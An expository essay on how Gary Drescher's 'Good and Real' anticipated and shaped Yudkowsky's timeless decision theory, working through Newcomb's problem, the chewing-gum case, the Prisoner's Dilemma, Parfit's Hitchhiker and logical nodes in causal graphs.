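# Gary Drescher's influence on Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory

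## What problem were Drescher and Yudkowsky both trying to solve?

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of how an agent with given beliefs and aims ought to choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky outlined it on the website LessWrong in 2009 and set it out at length in a 2010 paper. Under TDT, you choose as though you were setting the output of the abstract computation you carry out, wherever else that computation runs. Gary Drescher had already reached some of the theory's best-known verdicts in his book *Good and Real* (MIT Press, 2006). He reached them differently, by arguing that you can have a choice about things your action neither changes nor causes. The overlap raises the question of how much the theory owes to the book.

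Both men came to the subject from artificial intelligence. Drescher earned a doctorate in computer science at MIT under the AI pioneer Seymour Papert. His thesis, *Made-up minds* (Drescher, 1989), became a book in 1991. *A Constructive Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined* (Ramstad, 1992) summarises its subject as a learning system that controls a simulated robot and gathers information about what the robot's actions cause. Drescher was later a visiting fellow at the Center for Cognitive Studies at Tufts University, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett directed. Drescher's *Good and Real* covers much more than the thesis. According to Tom Clark's 2006 review, it discusses consciousness, quantum mechanics and the apparent flow of time, and devotes its last third to choice and ethics in a deterministic universe.

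Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He described his field as self-modifying AI in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), a blog post that explains why he wanted a new decision theory.

### Newcomb's problem

Drescher and Yudkowsky both used Newcomb's problem as their test case, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already studied you, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Nothing you do now will change what the boxes hold.

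| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The story needs no backward causation or trapdoor. In his 2009 Singularity Summit talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) described a predictor that takes a detailed snapshot of your surroundings a few minutes beforehand and simulates what follows faster than real time. He conceded that this is physically a little implausible, but it involves no contradiction.

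In either column of the table, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. Decision theorists call this dominance, meaning that one act does better than another in every possible state of the world. Yet almost everyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000, while almost everyone who takes one leaves with $1 million.

Two rival theories line up behind these two observations. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things stand. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects are best. Both multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results. They differ over which probability to use:

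- EDT: value of act A = Σ P(S given A) × U(A and S)
- CDT: value of act A = Σ P(S would hold if A were done) × U(A and S)

Here S ranges over the possible states of the world (opaque box full, opaque box empty) and U measures how good the outcome is. The CDT formula follows a 1972 proposal by Robert Stalnaker, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed in print in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lists several other formulations, which give the same answer to Newcomb's problem.

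Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and measure value in dollars. Given that you take one box, the chance that it is full is 0.99, so EDT values that act at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that you take both, the chance falls to 0.01, and the value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So EDT favours taking one box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) works through the same case but gives $999,000 for one box, an error that doesn't change which choice EDT favours. With these payoffs, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

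CDT treats the probability that the box is full as a fixed value p whichever act you consider, because your act does not cause the prediction. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more for every p, so the predictor's track record does not affect the choice.

Philosophers have never agreed on whether to take one box or both. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 39.0% favoured taking both and 31.2% favoured taking one. The usual taunt against two-boxers is to ask why they aren't rich if they are so rational. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can grant that it would be rational, before the predictor arrives, to cultivate a disposition to take one box. They still maintain that once the boxes are in place, taking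 both is the rational act.

Drescher and Yudkowsky both rejected this reply, for similar but not identical reasons. Drescher likened the two-boxer's complaint to that of a student whose examiner gives points only for wrong answers. The student can fairly complain of being penalised for knowing the subject, but in Newcomb's problem you learn about the rigging before you choose and can take it into account. Yudkowsky argued that a being that paid people for carrying a certain gene, or for settling choices by alphabetical order, would be rewarding something other than the quality of their decisions. Newcomb's predictor, however, pays anyone it expects to take one box, however they reason. He concluded that a rational agent should never envy another agent's mere choice.

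Yudkowsky's professional interest in self-modifying AI made the problem more pressing. Causal decision theorists agree that if you could bind yourself to taking one box before the predictor examined you, you should, because binding yourself would then cause the box to be full. A program that can edit its own code can easily bind itself, so an AI built on CDT that foresaw Newcomb's problem would rewrite itself into one that takes one box. Yudkowsky later called this a lack of reflective consistency, meaning that an agent using CDT would choose to replace it with something else. He admitted that this criticism was not decisive, and a causal decision theorist can answer it by holding that the best disposition to have sometimes differs from the best act to perform. But anyone designing such an AI would still want to know what it would turn itself into.

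### Why evidential decision theory is not the answer

If taking one box is correct, EDT looks like the obvious theory to adopt, but it also gives advice that almost nobody would accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the essential feature of a Newcomb problem is that an inferior act is correlated with a good state that it does not bring about. Either a predictor or a gene can produce such a correlation.

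Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, makes the case with a chewing-gum version of what philosophers call Solomon's Problem. A medical study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who do not. That looks like a good reason to give up gum. Then a further study reports that most gum-chewers carry a gene called CGTA, and breaks the death rates down by gene:

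| | CGTA present | CGTA absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Do not chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

Carriers of the gene are highly prone to abscesses. The researchers suppose that natural selection has given them a taste for gum because gum protects the throat. Whichever column you belong to, chewing lowers your risk, by ten percentage points if you have the gene and by three if you do not. Gum-chewers die more often only because so many of them are carriers. (The headline rates must be rounded, since the table allows chewers a death rate of at most 89% and abstainers one of at least 11%.)

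If, for example, 95% of chewers and 5% of abstainers carry the gene, the overall death rate is about 85% among chewers and 15% among abstainers. If you don't know whether you carry the gene, and you treat your own act as evidence in the same way, chewing gum raises your estimated risk of death. EDT, applied directly, therefore recommends abstaining. But abstaining can't remove a gene you were born with, and it deprives you of the gum's protection. CDT correctly recommends chewing, because it holds the probability of carrying the gene fixed across both acts, as it held the contents of the box fixed.

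Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence. If the gene works by giving people an urge to chew, you can notice the urge before you decide. Chewing then gives you no further evidence about your genes, so EDT no longer advises against it. But as Yudkowsky and Soares note, versions of EDT amended in this way also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so they give up the verdict that made EDT attractive.

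Under CDT, you take both boxes and chew the gum, while under plain EDT, you take one box and don't chew the gum. Someone who thinks agents do best by taking one box and chewing the gum has no standard theory to follow. Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that no rational agent could consistently do both, and their argument has some force because the two cases have a similar structure. In each, a background fact that your act does not affect determines nearly all of how well you do, and you then choose whether to accept a small sure gain.

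A thought experiment that Yudkowsky and Soares trace to the 2010 paper suggests that the likeness is incomplete. Suppose a follower of CDT has the chance to make two binding promises. One commits her to take a single box, and takes effect before the predictor makes its prediction. The other commits her to forgo the harmless pleasure in the medical case (Yudkowsky and Soares use smoking, in a world where a lesion causes both the habit and the cancer), and takes effect before the disease develops. She would make the promise about the boxes, because it makes the million more likely, but refuse the one about the habit, because it does nothing for her health. So even by CDT's own standards, the two situations differ in a way that matters to a decision. The experiment shows that a theory could treat the two cases differently without being arbitrary, though it does not establish that one-boxing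 is rational once the prediction is in the past, which is what causal decision theorists deny.

Yudkowsky set out to find such a theory. He acknowledged in 2008 that verbal arguments for taking one box were easy to find. The hard part was developing what he described as "coherent math" that supports taking one box without producing absurd results elsewhere.

### Choice when everything is already settled

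Drescher came to Newcomb's problem through the older question of whether choice is compatible with determinism. If the universe is deterministic, the state of the world at one moment and the laws of physics fix everything that happens afterwards, including what you will do. It may then seem that nobody really chooses anything, or at least that deliberating is pointless, since you cannot change what will happen.

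Drescher answered with a simulated world. A program fixes the starting state of this world and every later step. An agent inside it can go one way and reach some fruit, or the other way and fall off a cliff. It works out what would happen if it took each path, compares the results with its preferences, and goes for the fruit. The outcome was fixed from the start, but the agent's calculation helps bring it about. An agent that decided calculation was futile and moved at random would do worse. On this account, choice is a kind of computation. Objecting that the agent made no choice because the result was predetermined is like objecting that a computer did not add up a column of figures because the sum was predetermined. Drescher makes the same point about a motor in a passage from the book that Clark quotes. The motor exerts force whether or not physics had already settled that it would.

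The fatalist argues that the future is fixed and he cannot change it, so there is no point in acting for its sake. The two-boxer in Newcomb's problem likewise argues that the contents of the box are fixed and he cannot change them, so there is no point in giving up $1,000 for their sake. Drescher held that the "same false intuition" drives both arguments.

A causal decision theorist need not accept the parallel. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student reasons that he will either pass the exam or fail it, so studying is wasted effort either way. This argument has the same form as the dominance argument for taking both boxes, and everyone agrees that it is a bad one. The standard explanation is that studying influences whether he passes. Likewise, the agent in the simulation causes itself to reach the fruit, whether or not the future is fixed, whereas taking one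 box does not cause a million dollars to be inside. On this view, one can reject fatalism and still take both boxes. Drescher's comparison therefore needs a further premise, that something other than causation can make it worthwhile to act for the sake of an outcome, and much of his argument about choice defends that premise.

Yudkowsky also connected the two topics, though less tightly. In his 2010 paper, he calls the dispute over determinism a "related debate" to the one over Newcomb's problem. He had made a bolder claim a year earlier in a LessWrong outline, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009), where he wrote that TDT and his earlier posts on the subject together dispose of the question of free will entirely. He held that upbringing and education can determine which person is making a decision, but that the decision is still up to that person. He added that effective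 choice requires determinism. Like Drescher, he wanted an account of choosing that applies to an agent made of ordinary physical parts, whose decisions other physical systems can in principle predict.

### The order of publication

Drescher's *Good and Real* came out in 2006. In a post on Newcomb's problem on 31 January 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he had already worked out a theory and started to write it up, but shelved it when he realised it would take a small book. The post does not mention Drescher. Yudkowsky posted an outline of TDT on LessWrong on 19 August 2009, about three years after Drescher's book came out. The Singularity Institute published the full paper in 2010, with *Good and Real* among its references. By his own account, Yudkowsky arrived at his central idea some time before he published it, so the publication dates do not show when he had it.

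## How does "Good and Real" justify acting for what you cannot cause?

Drescher starts by defining choice. In a passage of the book that Clark quotes, choosing means working out "what would be the case if this or that action were taken" and picking the action whose result one prefers. This definition does not mention causes. If the million would be in the box were you to take that box alone, you can take it for the sake of the million, whether or not your act puts the money there. Drescher calls the link between an act and what would be the case if it were done the subjunctive, or "would-be-if", relation. He condensed the argument in his 2009 Singularity Summit talk, which is the source of the steps and figures below except where the book is named.

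### A choice about the distant past

The agent in Drescher's simulated world goes for the fruit and avoids the cliff. It avoids the cliff because it works out that going left would lead to a fall, so it has to think about a fall that will never happen. Conditionals about acts that nobody will perform are therefore useful even where only one future is possible. In this case the subjunctive relation agrees with the causal one, since going left would cause the fall.

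Drescher then describes a case in which he can act for the sake of something he cannot cause. Suppose that only one history can follow from any complete state of the universe. Say that a state has property P if the laws of physics, applied to it, lead to Drescher's right hand being up a billion years later. If he wishes, on a whim, that the universe of a billion years ago had P, he need only raise that hand, or keep it down if he would rather the universe had lacked P.

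Drescher claims that he has exactly as much choice about P as he has about raising his hand, though he does not claim to change the past or cause anything in it. He thinks of causation roughly as the way the universe computes later states from earlier ones, and P belongs to an earlier state. Determinism fixes the position of the hand as firmly as it fixes the past, and only a fatalist concludes that there is no point in deciding whether to raise it. Someone who wanted the past to have had P, but kept his hand down because nobody can change the past, would be giving up something he could have had.

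A philosopher can reject this verdict. To say what would have happened if Drescher had kept his hand down, you have to suppose either that the past was different or that the laws of physics failed somewhere. Drescher keeps the laws and lets the past vary. The philosopher David Lewis, whose account of counterfactuals Drescher mentions in the talk, kept the past and allowed a small breach of the laws shortly before the act. On Lewis's account, the ancient universe would have had P even if the hand had stayed down, because its state would have been the same, and the actual laws applied to that state still lead to a raised hand. Drescher answered that the formal accounts of Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl are not necessarily the right ones for making choices, which may be true, but the raised hand alone does not establish it.

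A LessWrong reader objected to a different step. He argued that determinism makes it impossible for the laws and the earlier state to hold while the agent acts otherwise, but does not make acting otherwise impossible in itself. He therefore would not call the position of the hand unalterable, though he thought Drescher's main argument still held after this correction.

### Newcomb's problem, with closed and open boxes

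In Newcomb's problem, a million dollars depends on a property much like P. If you take only the opaque box, the predictor's snapshot captured a state that leads, by the laws of physics, to your taking only that box, so the predictor will have foreseen this and filled it. If you take both boxes, the snapshot captured a state that leads to your taking both, and the opaque box is empty. Causal decision theorists agree that the snapshot causes the money to be there or not, but they reject reasoning backwards from your act to the snapshot, which is the same step as reasoning from the raised hand to P.

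The philosopher John Leslie (1991) had already defended a similar idea. He imagined a universe with two matching halves, in which his double does whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he only has to throw a stone in his own. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and held that it guarantees results as well as true causation does. Drescher criticised the proposal.

The book also contains a stranger case, the transparent Newcomb problem, in which you see what both boxes hold before you choose. It looks as if this version could trap the predictor in a regress, because what you see depends on the prediction and the prediction depends on what you do when you see it. Drescher's rule avoids the regress. The predictor simulates a single hypothetical scene, in which you look into the large box and see $1 million. It puts the million in the real box if and only if the simulated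 you then takes that box alone. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses the same rule. The outcome then depends on how you would respond to each sight:

| If you saw the million | If you saw an empty box | What you find | What you get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take one box | Take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
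| Take both | Take one box | Empty box | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | Empty box | $1,000 |

A LessWrong reader suspected that the third kind of person makes the problem incoherent, because she would prove any prediction wrong. Drescher replied that under the book's rules she finds an empty box and takes it, without breaking any rule. The predictor forecasts only what she would do on seeing the million, so what she does on seeing an empty box cannot prove the forecast wrong.

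Suppose you look and the million is there. Taking both boxes seems certain to give you $1,001,000. CDT recommends it, and so does EDT, because once you have seen the money, neither act is evidence about whether it is there. Drescher holds that you should still take only the large box. If you were to take both, the simulation would have shown you taking both, and the large box would be empty. He lets this conditional override the fact that you can see the box is full.

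Drescher called this advice "more shockingly counter-intuitive" than he could hope to defend decisively in a short talk. But he pointed out that people who accept it do better, since the predictor never offers a million to people who reject it. Causal decision theorists can again reply that a good disposition does not make the act rational. Drescher agreed that a useful disposition is not enough. He wrote in a LessWrong comment that unless the disposition binds you, you still need a reason to act on it when the time comes, and it is hard to see why that reason should depend on whether you cultivated the disposition earlier. For him, the reason is what would be the case if you took both boxes.

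In a footnote in "Good and Real", Drescher finds a gap in a simpler argument for one-boxing. The argument is that, for all you know, you are the simulated person, in which case your choice causes the real box to be full or empty. But suppose the real you assumes that it is the real you. That assumption is true, even if it is unjustified, and nothing false follows from a truth. So if being real implies that taking both boxes pays more, then it does pay more. Uncertainty about who you are can therefore justify one-boxing only if one-boxing also pays for someone who knows that she is real.

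Section 6.3 of the book extends the idea with a dual-simulation version that includes a random event. You find the large box empty and can deduce how the event turned out. Drescher argues that you should still forgo the $1,000, because if you are someone who forgoes it in this case, you would have received the million had the event gone the other way. He evaluates the choice using the odds before the event, even though you now know the result. If the event were a fair coin flip, being willing to forgo the money would lose you $1,000 half the time and gain you $1 million half the time, an average gain of $499,500. Drescher acknowledged that the sacrifice is easier to justify if the event is a quantum one and the many-worlds interpretation is correct, since both results then occur. He thought that Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a later puzzle in which the agent is simply told how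 a coin landed, makes the same point more clearly.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Predictors of this kind do not exist, so Drescher turned to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which does not require one. Two players each write down "cooperate" or "defect" without communicating. They play once, and each cares only about her own winnings.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get $99, other gets $99 | You get $0, other gets $100 |
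| You defect | You get $100, other gets $0 | You get $1, other gets $1 |

Whatever the other player does, you get $1 more by defecting. Standard game theory therefore recommends defection, and two players who follow it get $1 each when they could have had $99 each by cooperating.

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma amounts to two Newcomb problems side by side. Drescher's payoffs fit that description. The other player's cooperation is worth $99 to you whatever you do, like the million in the box, and defecting adds a sure $1, like the thousand. But Lewis thought defection was rational, so the equivalence doesn't by itself favour cooperation.

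Drescher's argument for cooperating assumes that both players are competent enough to find the correct answer, and that each knows this about the other. If you were to cooperate, that would be what correct solvers do, so the other player would cooperate too and you would get $99. If you were to defect, she would also defect, and you would get $1. Drescher compared inferring her choice from yours to predicting someone's answer to an addition problem by doing the sum yourself.

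This is Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, that ideally rational players of a symmetric game will choose alike and should reason from that. Caspar Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), dates the term to 1983 and finds the basic argument in Davis (1977) and Horgan (1981). He separates games in which the players know that they are all rational from games in which they know that they think alike. Drescher's version assumes only that the players know they are all rational, so a game theorist can reply that the correct answer is to defect. If you cooperated, you would be making a mistake, and the other player, who makes none, would still defect. Stipulating that both players are correct does not settle whether you should hold fixed your own competence or her move when you imagine choosing differently. The argument is stronger if she is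 an exact copy of you, because she would then make any mistake you made.

Real players are never perfectly matched, and Drescher said he knew of no entirely satisfactory treatment of players with limited rationality. A calculation that is not his shows how much matching the payoffs require. Let q be the probability that the other player's move would match yours, whichever move you made:

- Cooperate: q × $99 + (1 − q) × $0 = 99q
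- Defect: q × $1 + (1 − q) × $100 = 100 − 99q

Cooperating is better when 99q > 100 − 99q, that is, when q > 100/198, or about 0.505. If q is 0.9, cooperating is worth $89.10 and defecting $10.90. The threshold is low because these payoffs make defection only slightly tempting. If mutual cooperation paid $60 each and mutual defection $40, with the other payoffs unchanged, q would have to exceed about 0.83 for cooperating to be better.

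A causal decision theorist would object to the use of q. In her view, the other player cooperates with some probability p whatever you do. Cooperating is then worth 99p and defecting 99p + 1, so defecting is worth $1 more whatever p is. She can agree that the two moves will probably match and still hold that this correlation should not affect your choice. The calculation with q shows that even a weak link between the moves would justify cooperating if it were the right kind of link, but it doesn't show that the link is of that kind.

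### From cooperation to the Golden Rule

In chapter 7, "Deriving Ought From Is", Drescher tries to build an ethics on this foundation. The Prisoner's Dilemma is too narrow for this because it involves two people who can each benefit the other. He generalises it to cases where the person you help need not be the person who helps you. Your decision whether to help a stranger may mirror someone else's decision whether to help you. The people who help you may never learn what you did, and you may already know that they have helped you. If you do know, you are like someone who can see the million in the transparent box, and Drescher's answer is again to act for the sake of something you already have.

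The result resembles the Golden Rule, or Kant's categorical imperative, of treating others as you would like others to treat you in similar situations. Drescher uses the terms "subjunctive reciprocity" and "acausal self-interest". He distinguishes asking what's in it for you, which concerns what your act would cause, from asking how you would like it if others treated you that way. The effects of a generous act may be a net loss to you, but Drescher still justifies it by your own goals, because of how others would act if you acted that way. Clark notes that, unlike Kant, Drescher assumes nothing beyond the physical universe and the goal-seeking machines within it.

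How much generosity this supports depends on how closely other people's choices mirror yours. Oesterheld accepts the reasoning and also thinks you may have reason to help people who can never help you. But he argues that superrationality has few implications for dealings between people on Earth, where we usually have better evidence of how others will behave than our own decisions. He looks for its main applications among distant civilisations in a very large universe. If he is right, Drescher's argument may be sound but explain little of everyday morality.

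One LessWrong reader thought chapter 7 had a fatal flaw because it overlooked an important difference in incentives between Newcomb's problem and the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Newcomb's predictor gains nothing from a mismatch between its forecast and your choice, whereas another player gains $1 by defecting if you cooperate. Both players therefore have a reason to look for a way to break the symmetry. Someone replying in the same thread agreed that the incentives differ and that this may complicate the logic of the game, but suggested treating the decision to spend effort looking for a way to defect as itself a defection, or as a probabilistic one. Two players who reason alike would then both search or both refrain, and would do better to refrain. This argument helps with near-copies, but does little for strangers who only partly resemble each other.

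### Is the subjunctive relation more than a correlation?

In an April 2009 review of *Good and Real* on his blog, Peter McCluskey agreed with Drescher's conclusions about Newcomb's problem, superrationality and morality, but found the reasoning unconvincing. He described the subjunctive relation as intermediate between a causal relation and a correlation, but could not see why it should count as more than a correlation unless it is equivalent to a causal relation. A LessWrong reader who quoted the review had the same difficulty and was concerned that neither evidential nor causal decision theorists had responded to Drescher's ideas.

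Acting on mere correlations leads to bad decisions. A careful pedestrian steps into the road only when it is clear, so her stepping out is strong evidence that no car is coming. But stepping out in front of a lorry would not make the road clear. The chewing-gum case shows the same problem. Drescher therefore needs a relation that connects your choice to the predictor's forecast without also connecting the gum to the gene.

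McCluskey's own solution was to say that choosing one box causes the money to be there, in a counterintuitive sense of "cause". In his view, you make a choice at one time and only later observe that it is irrevocable, so the real choice can come before the prediction. He thought Drescher came close to this answer when discussing Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone offers you a fortune for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin tomorrow, whether or not you then drink it.

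Drescher raised a difficulty for a similar proposal, disposition-based decision theory, in a LessWrong comment. The predictor could have taken its snapshot before you were born, or before humans evolved. One-boxers could still expect to do better, but they could never choose early enough to influence the prediction. McCluskey's solution has the same difficulty, unless he lets a choice cause events that precede the chooser.

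Yudkowsky and Soares later gave a different answer, based on a relation they call subjunctive dependence. If two calculators both compute 6288 + 1048, and one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure the other will too, because they perform the same calculation. The two calculators may also both happen to be pink, but if one had been green, the other would still have been pink. Only the matching sums are a case of subjunctive dependence. This distinguishes the predictor's simulation of you from an accidental correlation. However, it also requires you to reason from a logical impossibility, because you must say what would follow if a calculation had a different result from the one it has.

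Drescher's comparison between the Prisoner's Dilemma and addition supports the same conclusion, but he did not develop it into a definition. The person who replied in the LessWrong thread thought Drescher was making partial progress towards a solution rather than presenting something well defined, and doubted that Drescher would disagree. Drescher's talk supports that reading, since he introduced his arguments as "merely intuitive" and used them to suggest what answers a successful theory should give in a few test cases. He said that a fully convincing argument would require a convincing theory of the would-be-if relation, which he had not presented. He also said that the book sketches what could be seen as a modified form of evidentialism, though he later came to doubt that sketch.

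In a 2009 comment on LessWrong, Drescher stated what such a theory would have to justify. Suppose you and the simulation will each take one box. You could infer that if you took both boxes, the simulation would probably have taken both as well, which supports one-boxing. Or you could infer that, although your choices actually match, they might not have matched if you took both, which supports two-boxing. A theory that simply assumes the first inference has assumed the answer to Newcomb's problem.

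## How does timeless decision theory work, and where does it part from Drescher?

Yudkowsky begins his case for tying your choice to the predictor's simulation with an example of two pocket calculators. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, one is on Mars and the other on Venus, and both are about to compute 123 × 456. You have examined both machines completely but have not done the multiplication yourself. If you then learn that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you can conclude that the one on Venus does too, before light could have carried a message between them.

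A standard causal graph does not allow this conclusion, though anyone would draw it. A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with rules for computing probabilities. One rule covers two variables that do not affect each other. If you know all their shared causes and have seen none of their shared effects, you should learn nothing about one variable from the other. For example, suppose someone on Earth seals copies of a letter in two envelopes and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. If you open one, you learn what the other contains, unless you had already read the letter. The calculators seem to break the rule, because you know their full physical history and can still learn about one display from the other.

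Yudkowsky later made the same point with bets. This time the calculators are in Mongolia and on Neptune, both calculate 678 × 987, and a trustworthy source tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You give each answer a probability of 50%. You would not pay ten cents for a ticket that pays $100 if the calculator in Mongolia shows the first number and the one on Neptune shows the second. If the displays were independent, that outcome would have a 25% chance and the ticket would be worth $25.

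To keep the rule, the graph needs a shared cause that you have not observed. You have observed all the physical ones, so Yudkowsky adds a logical node, a variable for the still unknown result of a known computation, with arrows to both displays. The node behaves like any other hidden cause. If three slightly unreliable calculators showed 56,088, 56,088 and 56,086, you would treat the displays as evidence about the true product. The arrows describe how uncertainty about arithmetic bears on uncertainty about physical things. Yudkowsky denied that they mean an abstract sum physically moves electrons.

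### Surgery on the agent's own computation

Yudkowsky next treats a decision as the result of a computation. He imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer, so that a predictor can copy it exactly. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy and runs the copy through Newcomb's problem. At 8 a.m. Andy makes his own choice. Someone who had inspected Andy's state at 7 a.m., without working out where it would lead, would still expect Andy and the copy to choose alike. By the calculator argument, the graph needs a logical node for the result of Andy's decision computation. Arrows run from this node to Andy's choice and to the copy's choice, which determines what goes into the box.

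This graph describes only what to believe. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a person could accept the graph without accepting TDT's advice, which also depends on a choice about where in the graph to intervene.

Judea Pearl's counterfactual surgery is a method for computing what would have happened if one variable had been different. You set that variable by hand, cut it off from its causes and recompute only its effects. *Decision theory*, a LessWrong post from September 2009, gives the example of a beach where the season affects the weather, and the weather and the day of the week affect how many people turn up. To estimate the crowd on a certain Wednesday if it had been sunny, you set the weather to sunny and keep the day and season as they were, without inferring that it would have been summer.

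On Yudkowsky's reading, CDT performs this surgery on the physical act. It cuts Andy's choice at 8 a.m. off from everything that produced it, so the contents of the box stay the same whichever act he considers. TDT instead performs the surgery on the logical node upstream of both Andy's choice and the copy's, so the two choices change together. Yudkowsky argued that CDT requires Andy to imagine a world in which one computation has two different results, as if 678 × 987 came to one number in Mongolia and another on Neptune. He also thought it odd that a causal decision theorist would use one graph to predict a thousand other players correctly and a different graph for his own choice.

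The 2009 outline gives the rule for choosing as a formula, here in slightly tidier notation:

Choose the A that maximises Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

- A is one of the available actions.
- The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and U(O) measures how good each outcome is.
- The symbol □→ means "if the first thing were so, the second would be so". Surgery on the graph supplies the answer.
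- "This computation" is the very calculation that the formula describes. It refers to itself by the same kind of trick that lets a program print its own source code.
- The upright bar means "given", and "rest of universe" covers what else the agent knows, including the starting state of its own computation.

The CDT formula has the same form, except that the supposition is that you do A, rather than that your computation yields A.

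Surgery also prevents a mistake that Drescher described in a LessWrong comment. Suppose an agent can take any of seven actions, A1 to A7, where A1 is worth 1, A2 is worth 2, and so on. The agent works out that A7 is worth 7. Turning to A6, it reasons, "I always pick the best action, and I have one worth 7. So if I were to pick A6, A6 would have to be worth at least 7." The inference is sound, but A6 is worth 6. An agent that reasons this way cannot compare its options, because any option it supposes it has chosen looks at least as good as the best one.

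Yudkowsky replied in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) that the faulty step runs backwards, from the result of the computation to the values that produced it, and that surgery cuts exactly those links. In the discussion below the post, he added that the inference would be correct for an agent with amnesia who learned from a reliable witness that it had picked A6, and is wrong only for an agent that is still deciding. He compared this to the Kennedy assassination. If you learn that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, you conclude that somebody else did. But if you ask what would have happened had Oswald not fired, the usual answer is that nobody would have shot Kennedy.

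### Newcomb's problem, the gum and the hitchhiker

When the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses an exact copy of Andy, setting Andy's node to "one box" means that the copy also takes one box, the predictor fills the box, and Andy gets $1,000,000. He gets $1,000 if the node is set to "both boxes". If the predictor only approximates Andy, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to it. Both acts then have the same values as under EDT, because the act is evidence about the box only through things downstream of the computation.

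In the gum case, the gene lies upstream. Yudkowsky supposes that people with the gene and people without it run different decision computations. The gene settles which computation a person runs, but it has no influence on what that computation yields, just as no gene affects the value of 123 × 456. Surgery therefore leaves the probability of carrying the gene at some fixed p, and the risks of death are:

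- Chew: 0.89p + 0.08(1 − p)
- Abstain: 0.99p + 0.11(1 − p)

If p is 0.5, they come to 48.5% and 55%. Chewing is safer for every value of p, so TDT agrees with CDT here. A follower of EDT thinks that if she had abstained, she would probably not have the gene. But a follower of TDT reasons that if her computation had yielded "abstain", everyone else who runs it would have abstained too, so abstaining would no longer be a sign of good genes.

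Yudkowsky added that an agent who knows its own desires can often tell whether it has the gene, which is the tickle defence again. Drescher answered with a smoking case in which everybody wants to smoke and the gene only strengthens the desire, so you may not be able to tell from your own craving whether you have the gene. His example affects the estimate of p, but TDT's recommendation does not depend on p.

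Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a case where CDT and EDT both do badly. You are dying of thirst in a desert when a driver stops. He is as selfish as you are and very good at reading people. He will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him $100 when you get there, and nothing can force you to pay. Once there, you would keep the money under CDT, because paying would cause nothing you want. You would also keep it under EDT, because you already know you are safe and paying is not evidence of anything better. The driver foresees this and leaves you in the desert.

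Under TDT, you pay. The driver's forecast depends on the result of your computation, so if that result were "don't pay", he would have driven off without you. If you value your life at $1 million, paying is worth $999,900 and refusing is worth nothing. You reach this answer even in the city, where you can see that you have been rescued. Yudkowsky explained in his reply to Drescher that an agent that already knows some consequences of its computation still recomputes what they would have been if the result had been different. So the "rest of universe" that the agent holds fixed cannot include the fact that you have arrived.

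### Where the two theories agree

Drescher gave the same kind of advice for the transparent Newcomb problem, where you give up $1,000 for the sake of a million dollars you can already see. He and Yudkowsky also agree on the ordinary Newcomb problem and on the Prisoner's Dilemma. With Drescher's payoffs, a follower of TDT who plays against a copy of herself compares $99 for cooperating with $1 for defecting. If the other player's move does not depend on any computation like hers, surgery does not change that move, and she defects. Drescher's argument has a similar limit, since his player cooperates only because the other player is solving the same problem correctly.

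Their accounts of determinism are also similar. Drescher's 2009 talk ends with the slogan "Inalterability does not imply futility". In the deterministic world he describes, things change from moment to moment, but no event changes from what it was always going to be. In the last section of his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky proposes that decision theorists talk about determining outcomes instead of changing them. An egg can change, by being whole at seven o'clock and broken at eight, but the future can't, because it has no earlier version to differ from.

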